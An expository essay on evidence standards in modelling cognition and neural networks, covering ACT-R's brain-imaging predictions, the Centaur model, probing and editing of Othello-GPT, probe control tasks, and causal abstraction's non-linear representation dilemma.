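*F* is a scaling constant. In the memory task, *F* was 720 ms and the easiest items had an activation of 1, which gives 265 ms. To model algebra, a researcher would have to estimate new values from students' response times.

### Predicting the scanner signal

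A functional MRI scanner measures the BOLD (blood-oxygen-level-dependent) response, which rises and falls over several seconds after a brain region becomes active. To predict this response, ACT-R researchers first assign each module to a region. In *The Neural Correlates of Problem States*, Borst, Taatgen and colleagues (2010) assign the visual module to the fusiform gyrus, the manual module to the precentral gyrus, retrieval to the inferior frontal sulcus and problem representation to the intraparietal sulcus. They define each region as a block about 15 mm across at specified coordinates. Anderson's group assigns the goal module to the anterior cingulate cortex.

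The researchers then run the model and record when each module is active. Let D(*t*) be 1 while a module is working and 0 otherwise. The predicted signal in its region is

B(*t*) = ∫₀ᵗ D(*x*) · h(*t* − *x*) d*x*, with h(*t*) = *m* (*t*/*s*)^*a* e^(−*t*/*s*).

Here h is the standard blood-flow response to one brief moment of activity. It peaks *a* × *s* seconds after that moment, and *m* sets its height. The integral adds up the responses to all the moments when the module was working.

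ACT-R doesn't specify *m*, so researchers estimate it from the scans. The theory can therefore predict how the signal in a region will differ between problems, but not how strong it will be. In the example, the problem representation module works for 400 ms in total. For 4x = 8 it would work for only 200 ms, so the total parietal response should be half as large. If the response were the same for both equations, that would be evidence against the model or against assigning the module to that region.

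Assigning brain regions to modules can also be circular. If researchers choose the region whose signal best matches a module's predicted activity, the match in those scans isn't evidence for the module until the same region matches again in new people doing a different task.

Two algebra experiments tested the effects of practice. In ACT-R, practice raises the activation of stored facts, which shortens retrieval and should reduce the prefrontal signal. *Predicting the practice effects on the blood oxygenation level-dependent (BOLD) function* (Qin, Sohn and colleagues, 2003) used this mechanism to predict how the signal would change as people practised an artificial algebra. *The change of the brain activation patterns as children learn algebra* (Qin, Carter and colleagues, 2004) reports scans of children learning to solve equations. The same regions were active as in experienced adults, and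 the prefrontal signal again fell with practice. But the parietal signal also fell, which it hadn't done in adults.

Qin and colleagues suggested that adolescents' brains change more with practice, and presented a model that accounts for both the behaviour and the scans. They may be right, but a theory that can fit both a parietal decrease in children and no decrease in adults is only weakly tested by the parietal results unless it predicted beforehand which group would show which result.

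### Settings fixed in advance and settings fitted afterwards

The memory task makes it easier to see which parts of an ACT-R model come from the data it is supposed to explain. Twenty people memorised 32 pairs of words, such as "flame–cape". They then judged whether they had studied each of a series of pairs, in up to 1,040 trials per person. Some pairs were as studied, some recombined words from different pairs, and some contained only new words. Each studied word belonged to either one pair or two.

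Anderson and colleagues compared people's average response times with the model's:

| Pair on the screen | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Studied, words from one pair each | 994 ms | 948 ms |
| Studied, words from two pairs each | 1,189 ms | 1,216 ms |
| Recombined, words from one pair each | 1,061 ms | 1,120 ms |
| Recombined, words from two pairs each | 1,342 ms | 1,303 ms |
| New words | 702 ms | 696 ms |

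Earlier work had fixed the 50 ms for each rule, the 200 ms for comparing a memory with the screen, and the times for finger movements. Anderson and colleagues estimated *F* and the maximum activation from the response times in this experiment. They also estimated that recalling the meaning of a new word takes 256 ms, and cut the time for reading a word from the usual 85 ms to 45 ms to match the speed of early processing. The model's way of rejecting new words came from a suggestion in a 2015 analysis of the same brain recordings.

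So the model had three estimated numbers and one altered setting to match five averages, and it still gets one pattern backwards. Belonging to a second pair slowed people more for recombined pairs (281 ms) than for studied ones (195 ms), but in the model the slowdown is larger for studied pairs (268 ms) than for recombined ones (183 ms). A reader who checked only how close the model came to each average would miss this.

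### Roberts and Pashler's objection

Psychologists often support a theory by adjusting its free parameters until it closely fits the data. Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, called this a mistake. They argued that a reader also needs to know which outcomes the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those outcomes out, and how likely other outcomes were beforehand.

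The practice experiments have trouble meeting the third requirement. ACT-R did rule something out, because a rise in the prefrontal signal with practice would have counted against it. But many other theories would also predict less brain activity as a task gets easier, so the observed fall is only weak evidence for ACT-R's account of memory.

Joseph Rodgers and David Rowe replied in 2002 with six theories that, they claimed, had first gained support by fitting data well and had lasted. Three of them, including Kepler's, came from outside psychology. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler called those three examples of good practice, because anyone could see what each theory ruled out and how the data might have contradicted it. They found flaws in the three psychological examples and concluded that there might be no real counterexample.

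Vanpaemel (2020) accepts the objection and proposes a way to meet it in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*. The "prior predictive" is the range of results a theory predicts before anyone fits it to the data. The "data prior" describes which results were plausible without assuming the theory. A test is strong if the theory allows only a small part of what was plausible. For ACT-R, this would mean running a model with every reasonable setting before the scan and publishing the full range of signals it produces.

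### Finding stages in brain recordings

Each response time in the memory task is a total, and many different sets of stages could add up to it. Anderson and colleagues therefore looked for the stages in electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which track voltages on the scalp. They wanted a method to find the number of stages and their durations without taking either from ACT-R.

They assumed that every stage after the first begins with a "bump", a 50 ms change in voltage with a characteristic pattern across the scalp, so five bumps mark six stages. They also assumed that each bump is followed by a period of variable length in which the signal is noise averaging zero. The bumps are too faint to see in any one trial, and the researchers estimated that they account for only about 5% of the variance in the recordings. But the same patterns should recur over thousands of trials.

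The statistical model is a hidden semi-Markov model. "Hidden" means that nobody observes the stages directly, and "semi-Markov" means that their durations can vary. For *n* bumps, the probability of the recording from one trial is

P(recording) = Σ [ g(*t*₁) × … × g(*t*ₙ₊₁) × P(recording | bumps at these times) ],

where the sum covers every possible placement of the bumps. Each *t* is the length of a flat period, and g gives the probability of that length. In a trial of average length there are about 37 million ways to place five bumps, but an efficient algorithm can add them up without listing them. A computer then adjusts the bump patterns and average durations to make the recordings from all trials as probable as possible. With five bumps it has 56 numbers to adjust.

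Adding bumps always improves the fit to the same recordings, because each bump adds numbers to adjust. Anderson and colleagues therefore used cross-validation. They fitted the model to 19 people, measured how well it predicted the twentieth person's recordings, and repeated this with each person left out in turn. They accepted an extra bump only if it improved the predictions for significantly more people than chance would explain.

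Five bumps predicted 17 of the 20 people better than any smaller number did. Six bumps did better than five for 15 of the 20, which was also statistically significant, so by the method's own rule there should have been seven stages. Anderson and colleagues kept six stages anyway, partly because a five-bump version with durations taken from ACT-R did better on average than the six-bump version. The comparison was uneven, because the ACT-R version had different durations for different kinds of word pair, while the six-bump version used one set for all of them. Even so, the ACT-R version was better for only 12 of the 20 people, hardly more than chance.

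They also had a reason to doubt the sixth bump that doesn't depend on ACT-R. It fell in a period when the voltage stayed raised, which violates the assumption that flat periods average zero, so it may have been an artefact. This is plausible, and in their simulations the method counted one bump too many when the true bumps lasted 130 ms or more. But the final number of stages still came partly from ACT-R, the theory that the stages were then used to support.

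In other simulations, the researchers planted between one and eight bumps in artificial recordings, and the method recovered the correct number for at least 19 of 20 simulated people each time. This is good evidence that the method can find bumps, but not that human thinking produces a bump at the start of each stage, because the researchers built that assumption into the artificial recordings. Later users have kept the assumption. *Thalamic bursts modulate cortical synchrony locally to switch between states*, for example, applies the method to magnetic recordings of the brain and treats 50 ms bumps as the onsets of stages.

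ACT-R predicted the stage durations well. Its durations correlated 0.992 with those the method estimated freely for each kind of pair, though one stage is much longer than the others, so any theory with one long stage in the right place would score highly. Stronger evidence is that nearly all the difference between easy and hard pairs fell in the fourth stage, where ACT-R has retrieval. The difference could have appeared in any other stage, and response times alone couldn't have shown where it fell. A version with ACT-R's durations also predicted data from people left out of the fitting about as well as versions with freely estimated durations.

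Anderson and colleagues then analysed recordings that another laboratory had collected from 18 people. Each person memorised two, four or six letters and judged whether a new letter was among them. Average response times rose from 621 to 719 ms as the set grew. ACT-R and an older theory by the psychologist Saul Sternberg both implied that there would be four bumps and that set size would affect the third stage. Four bumps fit best, though the advantage over three was only marginally significant. But set size mainly affected the fourth stage, which is the decision stage in ACT-R. Anderson and colleagues called this the major unexpected result and took it as a sign that ACT-R's account of decisions needs more work.

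This failure counts in the method's favor, because a circular method would have put the effect in the stage the theory predicted. But the evidence against the third stage is weak, since the fourth-stage version was better for only 13 of the 18 people. If researchers add a variable comparison to ACT-R's decision stage, as Anderson and colleagues suggest, the theory will fit these recordings without having predicted them.

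### Where the names come from

The method finds bumps and durations, and names such as "retrieval" and "decision" come from ACT-R. In the letter task, ACT-R and Sternberg's theory implied the same number of stages and the same effect in the third stage, but ACT-R treats that stage as retrieval and Sternberg's theory treats it as a comparison with each letter in turn. The recordings could refute both theories at once, but stage counts and durations couldn't show which account of that stage was right.

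Three of the four bumps in the letter task closely resembled bumps in the word task, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 between their scalp patterns. The first bump had no clear match. This suggests that some of the same brain events occur in both tasks, regardless of how they are labeled.

Anderson and colleagues also compared the bumps with known brain signals. They took the bump that starts the decision stage to be the N2, a signal that an influential theory attributes to the anterior cingulate cortex detecting a conflict between possible responses. This gives the name "decision stage" a basis outside ACT-R, but not a very firm one, because the anterior cingulate also responds to many other kinds of mental demand, and studies disagree about whether people with damage there adapt less well to such demands.

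The best support for a stage's name comes from changing one feature of a task and seeing which stage gets longer. In an earlier fMRI experiment, which Anderson and colleagues summarise, Anderson and Jon Fincham gave people unfamiliar mathematical problems and found four stages, which they labelled encoding, planning, solving and responding. Planning took longer when a problem needed a new method, solving took longer when it needed more calculation, and responding took longer when the answer needed more keystrokes. Encoding time stayed the same because the problems all looked alike. Someone who rejected ACT-R could still accept these names, since the number of keystrokes in an answer doesn't depend on any theory of cognition. The same reasoning gives some support to the name "retrieval" in the word task, where giving each word a second partner lengthened the fourth stage.

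### Centaur: human choices without named stages

Centaur, a newer model of human cognition, has no named stages. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They made it by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on 160 psychology experiments, written out as text, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. Centaur learned to predict each person's next choice from the instructions and everything that had happened so far in the experiment.

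Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing. On average, Centaur assigned a probability of about 64% to the choices these people made, against 57% for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks and 56% for the original Llama (geometric means, calculated from the published scores). Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted people's choices better than Llama did on kinds of task it hadn't been trained on, including logical reasoning.

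They then tested whether training had made Centaur's activations more like human brain activity, although the training included no brain data. They used scans of 94 people playing a game of repeated choices. For each person and brain region, they fitted a regression on two blocks of scans to predict the signal from the activations, then tested it on a third block. Centaur's activations predicted the signal better than Llama's at every layer. In a second dataset, from five people reading sentences, the advantage was tiny and only just significant (0.007, 95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013).

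The comparison with Llama is a good baseline for the effect of training on human choices. But like a probe, the regression shows only that information is present, not which step of reasoning it belongs to. ACT-R predicts which brain region will respond to which step, and for how long, so it can be wrong in many more ways.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) accuses Binz and colleagues of a category error, arguing that Centaur models behaviour without cognition because it proposes no mechanism. It adds that Centaur could probably model any data with enough statistical regularity, even if people didn't produce the data. This is close to Roberts and Pashler's objection. Binz and colleagues do report that in a set of economic games, Centaur predicted people's choices with 64% accuracy but an artificial agent's with only 35%, much as human participants had. This shows that the finished model doesn't predict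 everything equally well, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because the same network might have learned to predict the artificial agents if they had been in its training data.

*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) disputes the claim that Centaur works across many domains. It describes every Centaur experiment as the same process, in which the model receives the opening text and all earlier outputs and produces the next output. Under this description, memory tests and gambling games are the same kind of task for Centaur, even if they are very different for people.

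Centaur may still help researchers find mechanisms. Binz and colleagues used it to improve a simple theory of how people choose between two products with expert ratings. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the theory didn't, and saw that people sometimes followed the best expert against the majority. A revised theory that weighed both the best expert's rating and the majority's predicted the choices about as well as Centaur, and people can read and criticise the theory's formula.

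*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines the two-step task, the game played during the brain scans. A player's first choice usually leads to one place and occasionally to another, and either may hold a reward. Some people repeat a first choice that ended in a reward. Others plan, choosing whatever is most likely to take them back to the rewarding place. Simulated runs of Centaur show the same mixture of strategies as a human population, although the paper argues that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for planning.

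Nobody gave Centaur a planning module, but training could have produced activations that do the same job. The choices alone can't show whether it did. Binz and colleagues propose to look for such structure inside the network in future work.

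## Othello-GPT: reading a board state from a network's activations

Researchers have already searched for structure that nobody designed in Othello-GPT, a much smaller network than Centaur. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it to continue lists of moves from the board game Othello, then searched its activations for the board position, which was never part of its input. The board is an unusually good standard for such a search because the rules of Othello determine the state of every square, regardless of what anyone thinks about neural networks.

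In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so working out the position from a list of moves requires tracking every change, which a short program can do.

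### A network trained only on moves

Othello-GPT has eight layers, each with 512 activations per move. Each move in its input is one of 60 symbols, one for each square that players can choose (four squares are already full at the start), and nothing in the input indicates which squares are neighbours. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on championship games from a collection of about 140,000. The top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the random-game version and 5.17% for the championship version, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

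To check whether the network had simply memorised games, the researchers retrained it without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. That removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate rose only to 0.02%.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, like the logistic regression described earlier, can only weigh the activations and add them up. Their nonlinear probe was a small neural network with a hidden layer, so it could combine activations in more complicated ways. The table gives the share of squares each probe got wrong, at the layer where it did best:

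| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Always guessing that a square is empty would be wrong 47% of the time. Probes on the untrained network did better than that because its activations carry some information about the moves even with random weights. Linear probes were only slightly more accurate on the trained networks than on the untrained one. The difference was large with nonlinear probes, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

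*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that the nonlinear probe may have computed the board itself. The same kind of probe couldn't find the board in the untrained network, which partly answers this worry. But training might have arranged the moves in a form that made the rest of the calculation easy for the probe.

### Changing the board inside the network

Li and colleagues next tested whether the network used the information. They took an unfinished game, chose a square, and adjusted the activations until the probe reported a different colour there:

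x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x.

Here x is the list of activations, L measures how far the probe's output is from the desired board, and α sets the size of each adjustment. The researchers had to repeat the edit over several layers, because later layers would otherwise partly restore the original board.

The rules of Othello determine which moves should be legal after the edit. When there were N legal moves, Li and colleagues took the network's top N predictions and counted two kinds of error: illegal moves included and legal moves left out. Over 1,000 cases, the average fell from 2.68 errors without the edit to 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, with boards that no legal game could produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence because random damage to the network might have spoiled its predictions, but would hardly have produced the correct moves for a board that can't occur in training.

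### Black and white, mine and theirs

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network with different labels in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Their probes predicted whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), rather than whether it was black or white. The best linear probe got 99.6% of squares right with these labels, compared with 75.0% for black and white.

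A little arithmetic shows why the labels mattered so much. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Then

the disc is black when *m* × *t* = 1.

If the activations contain *m* and *t* separately, a linear probe can read *m* directly, but it can't find the colour because that requires multiplying the two numbers, and it can only add them. It can still identify the empty squares. Identifying every empty square and guessing the colour of each disc at random would give about 76% accuracy, close to the linear black-and-white probe's result. The nonlinear probe could do the multiplication, so the worry about nonlinear probes was partly justified, although the probe was probably translating one set of labels into another rather than working out the flips.

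The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction to the activations to give a disc to the player about to move, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to remove a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. They also found that some of the network's attention heads, the components that carry information from one move to another, attend only to every second move. One would expect this if the network separates the two players' moves, and the finding doesn't depend on the probes.

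Both sets of labels describe the same boards correctly. Checking the probes' outputs against the actual board could therefore show that they were reading the position, but not in what terms the network stored it. Li and colleagues were right that the network represents the board but wrong that the representation is essentially nonlinear. Researchers who had tried only linear probes with black-and-white labels might have concluded that the network barely represented the board. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

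Researchers found the mistake because they could test both vocabularies on the same boards, where one was nearly 25 percentage points more accurate. An evaluator who labels a pattern of activations "wisdom" has no comparable set of known answers for testing that label against an alternative.

### How much the probe learns for itself

Three years before Othello-GPT, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to tell whether a probe reads a property from a network or learns the task on its own. Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that labelled each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types.

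For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. ELMo had no reason to learn these labels, so a probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which label. They defined a probe's selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A larger probe, with a hidden layer of 1,000 units, scored 97.3% and 92.8%:

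| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The largest probe could learn almost any labelling of the words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about how ELMo represents grammar. Results on the real labels alone don't show this problem, because all three probes do about equally well on them. Cutting the largest probe's hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered its accuracy on the real task and made memorising much harder.

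Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They therefore scored 71.2% on random labels with the first layer and 65.2% with the second. So control accuracy depends on both the probe and how easily it can identify individual words from the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) similarly objects that random labels don't guarantee that the representation contributes nothing to the control score. Low selectivity is a reason to distrust a probe's accuracy, but it doesn't prove that the property is absent.

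A control task also has to match the shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to probes that predict whether transplanting an internal state from a chain of thought will succeed. Transplants of early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position.

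In Othello, the obvious shortcut is to notice who placed each disc and ignore the flips. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how far this would get a predictor. Given only who played on each square and how long ago, it was right about 80% of the time. Garg calls this score the floor and asks how much of the remaining gap a probe closes:

share of the gap = (probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor).

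Garg's linear black-and-white probe scored 74%, below the floor. The nonlinear version scored 89% and closed 45% of the gap. The linear mine-and-theirs probe scored 99%, against a floor of 81% for those labels, and closed 92%. These probes had fewer training examples than the original ones, so a low score is weak evidence against the network. Still, a linear black-and-white probe needs no information about flips to beat an untrained network, so the untrained network was too easy a baseline. A predictor that used rough rules to work out some of the flips would be harder to beat than Garg's.

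### Information the network may not use

The moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could work out the board from any activations that preserve the whole list of moves, even if the network never did so itself. A network may also compute something that its later layers don't use. A probe could read that information, but altering it wouldn't change the network's output.

Editing the activations tests whether the model uses the board state encoded in them, and in Othello-GPT the edits did change the predicted moves. The evidence is less clear late in the game. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which they could read the whole board correctly with the earliest at which they could read the correct legal moves. From about the thirtieth move onwards, the legal moves often appeared first. This was still true when they required only the squares that made those moves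 legal to be readable, rather than the whole board.

If the moves are available before the board is, the network can't have derived them from the finished board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it uses simpler cues late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal. Yet editing the network's representation of the board still worked in these positions, cutting the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network may have more than one way of finding a legal move. The edits show that the board representation can control the predictions. To test whether the network needs it late in the game, researchers would have to remove it and check whether the predictions got worse.

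### One board, many histories

Vafa, Chen and colleagues argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) that legal moves are weak evidence of an accurate internal model. In their version of Connect Four, players keep dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but its move is legal unless the column it picks is full. With columns 1,000 discs high, its move is legal in over 99% of positions.

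The difference between two positions may appear only several moves later. In one of their examples, two boards allow the same next moves, and the shortest sequence that is legal on one board and illegal on the other has four moves. Vafa and colleagues therefore test whole sequences in two ways:

- **Compression:** when two different lists of moves lead to the same position, the network should accept the same continuations after both.
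- **Distinction:** when two lists lead to different positions, the network should find the continuations that are legal after only one of them.

The random Connect Four program fails the distinction test completely, because it accepts everything.

Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. The turns the networks predicted were valid nearly 100% of the time, and their activations appeared to encode the taxi's location. But the street map implied by their predictions included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist, and their routes broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

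*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) summarises tests of two Othello networks, one trained on championship games and the other on random games. The championship network sometimes predicts a move after one opening but rejects it after another that leads to the same board. Replacing even a small share of its moves with other legal ones makes most of its games invalid. The network trained on random games doesn't have these problems.

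Vafa and colleagues count a move as rejected when its probability falls below a threshold, and a network trained on expert games ought to give bad moves a low probability. This might explain why the championship network rejects some legal moves, but not why it generates illegal ones after an unusual but legal move. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) criticises the reliance on sensitive thresholds and offers a test that doesn't need them.

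Earlier results had already suggested a possible weakness in the championship network. In Li and colleagues' version, the best probe got 9.4% of squares wrong, or about six per board. But a probe's average error can't show whether the network treats two move sequences that lead to the same position alike. Vafa and colleagues determined this with a black-box test that used only the networks' predictions and the rules of the game.

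### Replications and new rules

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the basic finding with seven language models that they trained on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report recovering the board with up to 99% accuracy and finding strong similarity between the features that different models learned. They regard this as considerably stronger evidence that language models form world models. Their results make it unlikely that the original finding was an accident of one network, but a readable board doesn't guarantee the consistency that Vafa and colleagues test for.

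In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on variants of Othello with different rules, and on mixtures of those variants. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty", the labels that Nanda and colleagues had found in one network, worked in all of these networks, though less well in those trained on mixtures.

Cao and colleagues then tested whether activations reveal broken rules by inserting illegal moves into games and training linear probes to detect them. The probes separated illegal moves from legal ones and distinguished between playing on an occupied square, failing to trap a disc, and playing out of turn. A second method, which needed no labels, measured how far the activations shifted from one move to the next. It scored a random illegal move higher than a random legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

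The rules of Othello define the labels here, so the standard is again independent. But the network saw no illegal moves in training, so a shift in its activations might mean only that the input was unfamiliar. Cao and colleagues leave causal tests for future work.

### Many small rules

Working out the board from a list of moves, one move at a time, can take up to 60 steps, but the network has only eight layers. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence that the network applies many rules at once, each covering a small part of the board. One rule is roughly "if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as theirs". This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the result.

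The researchers found similar rules for predicting moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, and individual neurons in the middle layers detected about three quarters of them almost perfectly. When the researchers switched off such a neuron in layers 3 to 6, the probability of the corresponding move fell by 1.5% on average, while the probabilities for other squares changed by 0.03%. The effect may be small because several neurons do the same job.

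In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Singh, Wen and colleagues automated the search by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. The tree uses a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board to predict when the neuron will be active. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

They checked the trees partly against the features picked out by linear probes, which they treated as ground truth. The trees and the probes both use "mine", "yours" and "empty", so some of the agreement between them may come from this shared vocabulary.

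Their interventions are better evidence. They switched off the neurons assigned to one pattern and compared positions where that pattern made a move legal with positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 5.8% of the target positions and 1.5% of the control positions. After seeing poor results for 12 squares near the centre, they left those squares out and got 7.7% and 0.76%. Because they made that choice after seeing the results, the fourfold difference is safer to rely on than the tenfold one. Even in the target positions, the move usually kept much of its probability, which suggests that the trees miss part of the mechanism. Singh and colleagues cite Maar's *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), on how the network tracks flips, as an example of a process that their rules don't cover.

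Lin and colleagues don't rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm, and readers of their post questioned whether that would conflict with describing it as a "bag of heuristics". One pointed out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves would also look like many unrelated local rules if it ran all its checks in parallel. Another noted that a network of this type can't feed its finished board back in as the starting point for the next move, so it may have to rely on partial rules. "Bag of heuristics" and "algorithm" could therefore describe the same computation, unless someone specifies an algorithm precisely enough to test it against the whole network.

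## Causal abstraction: matching a network to a proposed algorithm

Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced it. A researcher writes down the algorithm, including its intermediate results, and picks out the part of the network that supposedly holds each result. The researcher then copies that part's activations from a run on one input into a run on another. If the network follows the algorithm, its output should change in the same way as the algorithm's output does when the corresponding intermediate result is swapped. To use the method, researchers must state an algorithm precisely enough to test. People arguing over whether Othello-GPT uses heuristics or an algorithm had not done this.

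### Swapping part of one run into another

The algorithm takes the form of a causal model, in which an equation computes each variable's value from other variables. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value and computing the other variables as usual.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it computes (a + b) + c. If so, it should store a + b somewhere before it adds c. The researcher runs the network on a "base" input, (1, 2, 3), and a "source" input, (4, 5, 6), which normally give 6 and 15. In the algorithm, replacing the base's a + b with the source's gives 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then makes the same swap in the network with an interchange intervention, which copies the activations that supposedly hold a + b from the source run into the base run and lets the later layers finish.

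If the copied activations hold a + b and the later layers use them as the algorithm does, the network should output 12. If they have no effect, the output stays at 6. If they hold only a, the output becomes 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if they hold the whole input, it becomes 15.

Even an output of 12 leaves some doubt, because a network that computes a + (b + c) would also output 12 if the copied activations held b + c. Each number in the source is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base, so replacing any two of them adds 6. A source of (4, 5, 10) would be better, since the proposed algorithm would then give 12 and the alternative would give 16.

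Researchers repeat the swap on many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = (number of pairs where net(*b*, *s*) = alg(*b*, *s*)) / (total number of pairs).

Here net(*b*, *s*) is the network's output on base *b* after a swap from source *s*, and alg(*b*, *s*) is the algorithm's output after the same swap. A perfect match requires agreement on every permitted swap, including swaps of several variables at once. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the theory, uses IIA to measure how close an imperfect match is. But if the algorithm's answer changes in only half of the swaps, IIA will still be 50% when the swaps never affect the network's output.

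### Learning which activations to swap

Choosing the activations is difficult because a network may spread a + b across many neurons that also carry other information. Geiger and colleagues later developed distributed alignment search, in which a computer learns where to make the swap. It learns an alignment map, φ, which converts a layer's activations **h** into an equally long list of new numbers. One block of this list is supposed to hold the variable. The map has to be reversible, so that the researcher can swap the block and convert the list back into activations:

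**h**′ = φ⁻¹(block from φ(**h** of the source), everything else from φ(**h** of the base)).

In the original version, φ is a rotation. The computer adjusts φ until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible, without changing the network's weights. The researcher then measures IIA on new pairs of inputs.

The algorithm therefore supplies both the answers used to train the map and the answers used to mark the result. The Othello experiments kept these separate, because the probes' training did not reward correct moves after an edit.

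### Why any algorithm can match any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network perfectly, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long, as sentences and digital images do.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
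- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable. They proved that the second almost surely holds for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, when the weights are random and the numbers aren't rounded. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every possible output.

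The proof constructs a map that performs the algorithm's computation itself. In the addition example, each input produces a different pattern of activations. Because a single real number can encode any amount of information, the map can store the entire pattern in each number it outputs. The number assigned to a + b then determines a + b, along with everything else about the input.

After the swap, that number comes from (4, 5, 6) and the spare number comes from (1, 2, 3). Together they determine the algorithm's answer, 12. No ordinary run produces this combination of numbers, so φ⁻¹ can convert it into any unused activations that make the network output 12. The third assumption guarantees that at least one suitable setting exists, and because small changes to it leave the answer unchanged, there are infinitely many. The later layers therefore output 12 whether the network adds from left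 to right, from right to left or in some other way.

Under these assumptions, some map always makes the network match the algorithm, so the test can't fail and the likelihood ratio of a pass is 1. Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form, but if they allow any map, a match is no evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

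### Untrained networks that pass

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but an experimenter has to find one from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore tested how easy this is.

In Sutter and colleagues' first task, a network receives four short lists of numbers, x₁ to x₄, and outputs whether "x₁ equals x₂" and "x₃ equals x₄" are both true or both false. A small network with three layers of 16 neurons learned this with over 99% accuracy. They tested it against one algorithm that computes both equalities before comparing them, and another that computes only the left equality first. With linear maps, both algorithms matched the network much less well in the third layer, which seems to show where the network holds these results. With non-linear maps, which were small neural networks, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map also scored over 80% on an untrained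 network.

Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia, a family of open language models. In a typical sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the text breaks off after "Kristi gave it to". The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the first or the second name appears again, then answers with the other name. A non-linear map reached 100% IIA on models with random weights, at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models couldn't do the task even after full training. The researchers could still match the algorithm to them, though less accurately than to their untrained versions.

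These networks can't do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption. But the score counts only swapped runs, and each of those goes through a map that the researchers trained to produce the right answer. A high score can therefore reflect what the map has learned.

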